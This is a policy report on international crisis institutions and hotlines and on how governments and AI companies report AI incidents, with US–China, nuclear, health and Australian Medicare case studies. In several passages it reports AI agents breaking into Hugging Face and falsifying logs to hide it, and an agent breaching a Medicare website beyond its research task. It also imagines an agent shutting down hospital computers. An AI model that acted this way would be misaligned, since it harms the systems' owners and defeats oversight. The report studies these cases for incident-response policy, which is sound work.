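| Financial Stability Board | 2007–08 | April 2009 | April 2009, by enlarging the Forum | The Financial Stability Forum, founded in 1999 |
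| Swap lines | August 2007, worse from September 2008 | December 2007, with more in 2008 | December 2007 | Legal powers, experienced staff and a few open lines |
| Asteroid warning | January 2025 (astronomers later ruled out an impact) | 2013, with thresholds by 2017 | Before January 2025 | Telescopes, calculation centres, thresholds and contact lists |
| Y2K centre | 1 January 2000 (no false alarm followed) | February 1999 in principle, September 1999 signed | 30 December 1999 | A staffed centre with American data |
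| Joint Data Exchange Center | None that tested it | September 1998 in principle, June 2000 signed | None by June 2010 | An unused building in Moscow |

The table gives some support to the view that crises create institutions. Governments enlarged the Financial Stability Forum within months of the worst of the financial crisis, while one building went unrenovated through a decade without a new missile scare. But the dates make it hard to separate bodies built before a crisis from those built after one, because nearly every body that was ready for a crisis existed partly because of an earlier, smaller one, such as Apophis, the Norwegian rocket or the financial troubles of the 1990s. A modest scare may therefore be enough to start preparations.

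### What the record can't show

Six cases cannot establish how often governments act early, and the best-known cases are a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments consider 100 proposals for international bodies, each meant to address a different danger. Ten of the dangers lead to a crisis, and governments then build six of the ten proposed bodies. The other 90 dangers do not, but governments still build nine of those bodies. In this example, a crisis raises the chance that a body is built from 10 to 60 per cent, but most of the 15 bodies were built without one. If historians remember all six bodies built after a crisis but only two of the other nine, three-quarters of the famous examples will have followed a crisis.

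Success adds to the problem, because a body that prevents a disaster may leave no event to write about, and sceptics can say the danger was never real. Forgotten failures create the opposite bias. Few people remember abandoned projects like the Joint Data Exchange Center, so anyone who judges advance building by the asteroid network alone will overrate it.

### Signing is faster than engineering

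A shock can shorten negotiations, but it has much less effect on the time needed to build and test equipment. The Y2K centre began operating 108 days after the agreement was signed because the United States already had the satellites and radars, which left mostly installing equipment, agreeing on procedures and training people. The asteroid network depended on decades of investment in telescopes. Borzych writes that in earlier decades astronomers would have missed an object like 2024 YR4, or lost it before they could work out its orbit.

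The same difference matters for checking compliance with an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that a grave threat can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. It suggests that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or alarming experimental results might have a similar effect. After such a shock, governments could soon start interviewing staff at AI companies and protecting whistleblowers, though nobody knows how well this would work against a government determined to cheat. Monitoring through the chips themselves, or through devices attached to them, would probably be easy to circumvent until researchers had made substantial progress. Governments that want those methods to be ready when a crisis makes an agreement possible have to fund the research beforehand.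 They did this for the detection of nuclear tests, on which an international Group of Scientific Experts began work in 1976, twenty years before the test ban treaty.

Haste can also produce agreements that are hard to carry out. Steinbruner notes that when Clinton and Yeltsin announced their 1998 plan, officials had done very little preparation and had not yet worked out the essential details. Two years later, their governments still had not settled taxes or liability.

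### Plans that wait for a crisis

Kingdon's theory implies that governments in a crisis mostly choose from existing proposals, since they have no time to develop new ones. The cases largely fit this theory. The G20 enlarged a forum it already had, central banks returned to an instrument from the 1960s, and the Y2K centre was a small, early version of one the two presidents had already promised. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents, helped by guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued the year before.

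AI may now provide another example. In 2024, Ruhl proposed that the US and China sign an AI incidents agreement modelled on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. This order of events is what Kingdon would expect, though there is no proof that the break-in caused the agreement or that officials worked from Ruhl's proposal. The channel could still fail as the missile centre did if nobody settles the practical questions while leaders are paying attention.

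Even people who expect governments to wait for a crisis have a reason to support some preparation. A draft agreement or a tested instrument can cost little compared with a permanent institution, and having one ready makes a useful response to a crisis more likely. But people with a favourite plan will tend to propose it whatever the crisis turns out to be.

### A first crisis that nobody can learn from

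Every crisis in the table left governments able to respond afterwards. Shipping continued after the *Titanic*. The financial system survived 2008, and governments had enough money to repair it. The historical record could hardly include a catastrophe that left nobody to investigate it, so we cannot use that record to judge how well waiting would work against one.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the first serious AI crisis leaves no government able to act. Learning from the crisis afterwards would be too late, so only capacities that exist beforehand could reduce that risk, and only if they work in the crisis that actually comes. People who think the chance is close to zero have a reasonable case for waiting, because a survivable crisis would show them what to build and make others willing to fund it. Much of the disagreement about early preparation is about how large this chance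 is, and history offers little help in estimating it.

International bodies can learn from smaller incidents without a catastrophe, if those incidents resemble the larger danger closely enough. During the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers began sending urgent corrections to the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid positions. Its staff normally replaced old measurements once a month and did not at first know why these corrections were urgent. They made the changes by hand, and later began looking for ways to let the system accept corrections immediately.

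## Do governments use crisis hotlines when a crisis comes?

The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline in several of the worst crises of the Cold War. China has usually declined to answer US calls in a crisis, although the two countries agreed on their first leaders' line in 1998. China's record is more relevant to AI because the AI incident channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 will connect the United States and China.

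### How a hotline works

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum to set up a hotline, which opened on 30 August. It originally used teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent from a distance.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that the first hotline used telegraphs rather than telephone calls to "allow time to carefully read and then respond". Each government wrote in its own language, and translators at the receiving end worked from the original words. On a telephone, an interpreter would have had to translate at once, and a leader could have spoken carelessly.

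Both governments also needed to know that a message was genuine. They supplied each other, through their embassies, with paper tapes of random characters, and operators used each tape once to encode or decode a message. Only someone with the matching tape could send a message that decoded into readable text. This method also let each government keep its more sensitive ciphers secret from the other. Operators tested the line every hour by sending harmless texts, such as passages from literature.

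The 1963 memorandum reserved the line for heads of government. It required each side to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require the leader to reply. Other links connect defence ministers or duty officers and are easier to open, but the person who answers may lack the authority to say anything useful.

### Washington and Moscow

On 5 June 1967, hours after Israel attacked Egypt, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first crisis message over the hotline. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled his surprise that the line ended at the Pentagon, so somebody had to connect it to the White House. Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages during the six-day war.

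On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for American intervention in the war. This was an almost ideal use of a hotline, because the message was short, it concerned the sender's own forces, and the Soviet Union could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

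Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson replied over the line and also moved the American fleet closer to Syria, expecting the Soviet Union to notice. The fighting stopped that day. The messages' contribution is hard to judge, since the fleet's movement was also a signal and Israel had by then captured the ground it wanted.

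Freeman and McFarland report that Washington and Moscow went on to use the line dozens of times. They quote Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, though he had a reason to praise it because his department was proposing to upgrade it that year. The line also carried falsehoods. When President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, even though Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president.

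### Centres with daily work

In September 1971, the two governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which specified some occasions for using the hotline. Each government had to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also had to try to make the weapon harmless. Each side promised to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any test launch that would send a missile beyond its own territory towards the other.

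In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up separate offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, for routine messages such as announcements of missile tests. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Both opened in April 1988, with staff on duty at all hours. They exchange notices in fixed formats, and leaders don't have to take part.

Under New START, the arms control treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, or nearly six a day. These exchanges gave staff constant practice with real messages and confirmed that the equipment worked and that recipients could read the forms.

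Much of this practice depended on the New START treaty. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's notices, though it still announced launches of long-range missiles under a 1988 agreement. In November 2024, it used the centres to notify Washington about 30 minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The system worked during a major war, when relations between the two governments were very bad. But Moscow had its own reason to send the notice, because American sensors would detect the launch and might not show at once that the missile carried no nuclear warhead.

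The centres have also handled cyber incidents since 2013, which makes them a fairly close precedent for an AI channel. In October 2016, the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning but denied interfering, and the warning could do little to resolve a dispute over a deliberate operation.

### Washington and Beijing

In April 1998, the American and Chinese foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. The two governments agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008, added video to it in 2015 and set up a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. Freeman and McFarland describe how attempts at contact went in six tense episodes:

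| Episode | What the American side tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| 2001: an American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | US personnel sent radio messages asking for its return | The vessel acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
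| Autumn 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart on the defence link | He got through and reassured him |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | They could not reach them |
| 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin asked to speak to the defence minister on the defence link | The minister refused |

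This is a poor record, but only the 2020 and 2023 episodes were clear tests of the defence link, and it worked in one. In 2001 the ambassador made an ordinary diplomatic call, and in 2016 the messages went by radio to a ship. The list probably also leaves out some successes, because a call that settles a problem in private may never become public.

Beijing has cut off routine contacts as well. The two militaries hold regular talks on safety at sea under an agreement from 1998. China suspended them in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The talks were therefore suspended during the balloon crisis. But Beijing is often willing to negotiate new arrangements after a crisis has passed. Talks on the presidents' line followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, and the two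 militaries created a working group on crisis communication after a bad year for relations in 2020.

### Why Beijing doesn't answer

Chinese leaders tend to regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", as Freeman and McFarland put it. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. A dependable way for both sides to defuse accidents might make Washington feel safer about sending them. Rules for safe encounters could also imply that the patrols were legitimate.

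Beijing also thinks Washington has its priorities wrong. In its view, instability has political causes, above all the American failure to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests", and crisis procedures distract from these. Its response to the balloon incident fits this view. The Chinese defence ministry argued that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, although American officials expected the link to be most useful when the atmosphere was bad.

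Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal military strength, while China is weaker than the United States and so can't be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring an opponent. Chinese strategists have also described crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call might waste.

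Another obstacle is that decisions in the Chinese system come from the top, and a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer the hotline until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

These reasons would not all apply equally to an AI incident. A runaway AI agent could harm both countries, so warnings about it would not obviously encourage American patrols. Beijing could still object that an incident channel lets American companies release dangerous systems and apologise afterwards. Officials would still need approval from the top, though a better-designed channel could reduce the delay. Ruhl has proposed a text system that can acknowledge a message without a formal reply. Freeman and McFarland think this could let a junior official offer some reassurance without committing the government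 to anything.

The call in autumn 2020 suggests that Beijing will talk when it fears an imminent attack and the caller can reassure it. But this is only one case, and the defence link was not the only channel that helped. Participants in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from rival states) had told the Pentagon about China's fears.

### The AI incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on an AI channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day.

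ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together, and they are very short and nearly identical. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" instead of "SI". Both also announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

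Neither text defines an incident, names the offices that will operate the channel or sets a deadline for replies. It's also unclear what kinds of notifications each side would send (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The choice of offices matters because a technical problem could become a political one within hours. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). A technical office could handle lesser incidents, but it would need a fast way to alert the leadership to one involving nuclear command.

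China and the United States are also working on a separate military channel. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson later said that the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention AI or a signed memorandum. If the AI and military channels remain separate, officials will need to decide which one to use when an AI system causes a military incident.

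On 10 November, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the dialogue had already begun. Two days later, the governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

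Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The unwritten understanding on military decisions that VOA reported also came from this meeting. The channel's details were still unsettled that day, but the two sides were expected to define them within days, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session.

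Politics limits how far the United States and China will cooperate on AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead in AI and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Both men's positions are compatible with a warning line, because it requires neither side to share its technology or accept outside control.

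The channel also has to outlast the people who created it. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the dialogue was staffed. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope, partly modelled on the maritime talks. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency messages, which would give the operators some of the practice that missile notices gave the nuclear centres. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for relations with China who would stay on when administrations change.

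### An AI agent of unclear origin

Suppose the United States and China are in a dispute over Taiwan when an AI agent shuts down the computers of a large hospital in Shanghai, and patients die. Chinese investigators find that the agent runs on an American company's model, but that doesn't show who gave the agent its instructions. It could be part of an American attack, a criminal's tool or an agent that escaped from a test.

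The closest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed Chinese citizens. The US government said it was an accident, but many people in China did not believe it, and Jiang refused to speak to Clinton for several days. Chinese leaders could respond the same way to a call from Washington on an AI hotline, since they would be angry and under public pressure, and might see the call as an attempt to escape blame.

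Even if Beijing answered, it would learn very little from an American denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially put the chance of an American attack at 50 per cent. An innocent government would always deny responsibility, and a guilty one would deny it in 95 per cent of cases. A denial would then lower their estimate only to about 49 per cent.

Technical help would be much more convincing. Suppose Washington instead sends the addresses of the machines running the agent and a working method to stop it. An innocent government might manage this in 60 per cent of cases and a guilty one in 10 per cent. If the help arrives, the estimated chance of guilt falls from 50 to about 14 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 69 per cent, even though an innocent government would fail to provide help in four cases out of ten. So the channel is most reassuring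 if the sender can find out quickly what happened. Beijing could use the technical details even if nobody there was ready to reply.

The roles could also be reversed. If an agent built on a Chinese model cut power to part of Texas, American leaders would want to know within hours whether the Chinese government was responsible, while Chinese officials waited for instructions from their own leaders. An automatic acknowledgement would show that the American message had arrived, but not whether another attack was coming. American leaders might have to decide on a response before the Chinese government had decided what to say.

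EconoTimes describes the proposed channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's own models. This scope could also delay warnings if the sender must first establish whose model is involved, because neither government may know that in the first hours.

### Third states and companies

A hotline between two governments is less useful when the information about an incident is in other countries. The agent in Shanghai might be running on rented servers in Singapore for a customer in Brazil. Washington could tell Beijing what it knows, but it would have to contact the other governments separately, and it couldn't order a shutdown in Singapore. The victim may also be a third country, as in the breach that Australia reported.

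CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, would connect more than two governments in a nuclear crisis. Leaders would use simple devices to send short encrypted text messages to one government or several at once. Outsiders could inspect the hardware and software, so no government would have to trust secret equipment made by a rival. The network would pass messages through many relays and over several radio frequencies, which would help it keep working after an attack had damaged ordinary communications. No nuclear-armed state is known to have put CATALINK into service.

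A shared network is easier to expand than a set of bilateral lines. Connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states would take 36 bilateral lines, while a shared network needs only one terminal, or set of terminals, in each country. In an AI incident, the sender could also give every government the same technical details at the same time. However, more recipients mean more opportunities for leaks and more disputes over membership. Karson and Koh prefer a two-party channel because it is easier to coordinate and involves fewer competing political agendas. The two designs could coexist, with a bilateral line for sensitive exchanges between leaders and a wider network for warnings that every government may need.

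CATALINK could help a message get through, but it would not make a leader answer. It is also a system for governments, while the first people able to explain an AI incident usually work for a company. Even they may not know what happened. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. Until then, OpenAI could not have told the US government what to say over a hotline.

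## What has to be in place before one country can warn another of an AI incident?

A warning between governments will often start with something a company's employees notice. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the control system of a container port in China. Several people have to do their jobs before the US government can warn China's.

First, the company that developed the AI has to notice the incident. To do that, it needs searchable records of what its agents did, but an agent may falsify them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during the attack on Hugging Face. If the company has published the model's weights, the agent may be running on someone else's computers, where the company can see very little.

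Someone at the company then has to judge whether the event is reportable. Engineers may be unsure that their agent was responsible, and lawyers will worry that a report could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes agreeing on a definition of an AI incident and requiring companies to prepare a "national security case" before deploying an advanced system.

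A company that decides to report needs a government office that reads its messages at night and can recognise an urgent one. The office must find out how dangerous the break-in is, and the government must decide whether to tell a rival. Intelligence officials may want to keep quiet about the weakness the agent found, in case they can use it. Diplomats may fear that Beijing will treat the warning as a confession. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling, so officials would have to devise their own during the incident.

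The message must then reach a Chinese office that understands it, believes it and can get the port's operator to disconnect the affected machines. The people who understand it may lack the authority to act on it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that many of China's most experienced technical experts work in private research institutes, which cannot compel a company to open its records. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends walking through such sequences in advance and setting escalation points according to who can observe which data, and when.

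### Nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. That summer, government experts took less than four weeks to draft the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. States adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

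The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and the steps it is taking to protect people. Each state must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour, and answer their follow-up questions promptly.

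However, the convention sets no deadline in hours and does not define how much radiation abroad is significant, so the state where the accident happened decides both. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the duty, although the five nuclear powers of the time said they would report those too. The convention provides no inspections to find unreported accidents and no penalties for failing to report them.

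In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106 at levels harmless to health. No state reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied being the source. Even if it was, it could have argued that such low levels abroad did not oblige it to tell anyone.

In both cases, other countries could at least measure the radiation themselves, but the victim of an AI agent may see only what looks like an ordinary break-in, or may notice nothing.

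### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005, leave less to judgement. National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. They do this with a decision instrument, a flow chart with four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
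- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Because the 24 hours start at the assessment, a hospital or a city government can withhold bad news for weeks before the deadline applies.

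The WHO may act on news reports and other unofficial sources, because the drafters expected some states to stay silent. It can ask a government to confirm these reports, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share its information with other countries.

This part of the design mattered in the first weeks of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission posted a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on its website, where the WHO's office in China found it. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities about the cases on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allowed.

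More important facts took longer to become public. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but no genome was public until 11 January. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split over whether to recommend one. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited instead of acting on the declaration.

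The rules therefore helped get a first report out within days, but they could not make China share everything it knew or other governments respond. A channel between two countries would also lack a body like the WHO, which can ask questions when a government says nothing.

### What companies have to report

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and AI companies' duty to report incidents to them is recent and patchy. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

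California's law covers theft of model weights and loss of control only if somebody is killed or hurt, although GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes it simply as covering both. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. California may pass the reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to.

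New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. GCSP recommends about 72 hours as a common standard, arguing that aviation, nuclear power and public health already work this way. The comparison is loose, because although the health regulations allow 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 to report it, the nuclear convention sets no specific deadline.

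No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Lee and Hedlin. Two bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to report to regulators.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that have signed its code of practice must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). For serious cybersecurity breaches, the code allows five days. Staged reports partly address an objection from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers,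 whose *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warned governments against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

China has much shorter deadlines for cyber incidents. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), the rules sort incidents into four tiers and require reports for the top three. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other network operators have four. But the duty to report falls mainly on the organisation whose network is affected, which may know nothing about the AI agent responsible.

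China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Karson and Koh note. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body issued practical guidelines that divide incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and rank them by severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). These guidelines could help a company decide how serious an incident is, but they set no legal deadline for reporting it to Beijing.

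Outsiders can tell little about how well any of this works. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks. Chinese companies may still give their regulators information that they don't publish.

### The Medicare case

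In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then took public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

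Accounts of the date differ. According to the documents, the break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said 18 July, which is hard to reconcile with the documents.

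OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian government at 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, just under 83 days after the break-in.

The message went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told Australia's digital intelligence agency that afternoon and took the site offline at 6 p.m. The weakness had stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

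This account of the first nine days doesn't mention the American government. OpenAI wrote directly to a foreign agency, so the warning skipped the steps in which one government assesses an incident and tells another, but it was still slow. OpenAI had also missed an easier opportunity to give the warning. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email. It's unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in at the time.

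The table applies several deadlines to the case, counted from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the break-in.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention | "Forthwith" | 12 August, if taken literally | No, it is a comparison only |
| International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | 15 August | No, it is a comparison only |
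| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU code of practice, serious cyber breach | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful, since the victim was Australian and the harm minor |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
| What OpenAI did | No Australian deadline | 10 September | |

Every deadline would have passed at least two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But they all start only once somebody knows or has assessed what happened, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out. Even an instant report on 12 August would have reached Australia nearly eight weeks after the break-in.

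Australia now plans to require such reports. In November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, HeadTopics reports. It has not said how long companies will have, but it expects to give those that report promptly some protection from penalties. A new regulator would enforce the duty, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. For now, companies in Australia can choose whether to disclose a break-in by one of their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

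### A design for a US–China channel

The most detailed design for notification between Washington and Beijing comes from Karson and Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In provisional recommendations published in 2026 as a preview of a longer report, they propose a voluntary channel for exchanging technical facts about shared risks. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal, and they could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

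Civilian agencies would run the channel, because Karson and Koh think military links are especially likely to stop working when relations turn bad. Speed is another reason for a new channel, since they report that the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, twice as long as the health regulations allow a government to reply to the WHO.

Karson and Koh suggest that the American side copy the leadership of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For China, they consider making the Cyberspace Administration the lead agency instead of the foreign ministry, because messages would then reach technical experts immediately. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they recommend that it take part only as a state body.

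Three tiers would govern when and how the two sides use the channel. The recommendations don't define the tiers, but they build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge about risks. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that something has happened, and incident response is the joint work of containing the damage. If the tiers follow this distinction, staff could discuss a new kind of attack as part of routine information sharing, without either government declaring an emergency.

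A lower tier like this would be useful because Karson and Koh's definition of an incident is demanding. It excludes slow-onset harms, and it would also exclude the Medicare case, because Australian officials rated its impact as low and it needed no large-scale response. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to notify the other country would be unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, which would cover the Medicare case. Kyle Chan, however, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm.

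A high threshold spares staff from handling many minor notices, but they may then never practise and may miss the small break-ins that come before a large one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and considers near-miss reporting and the role of voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. The two governments could do something similar by firmly expecting warnings about grave incidents and holding an optional monthly exchange about lesser ones.

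The two countries would also need common terms for describing an incident. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on a reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2025. It gives governments a shared list of details to record about an incident, such as the harm, the system and the sector. But most of the items are optional, and China is not an OECD member.

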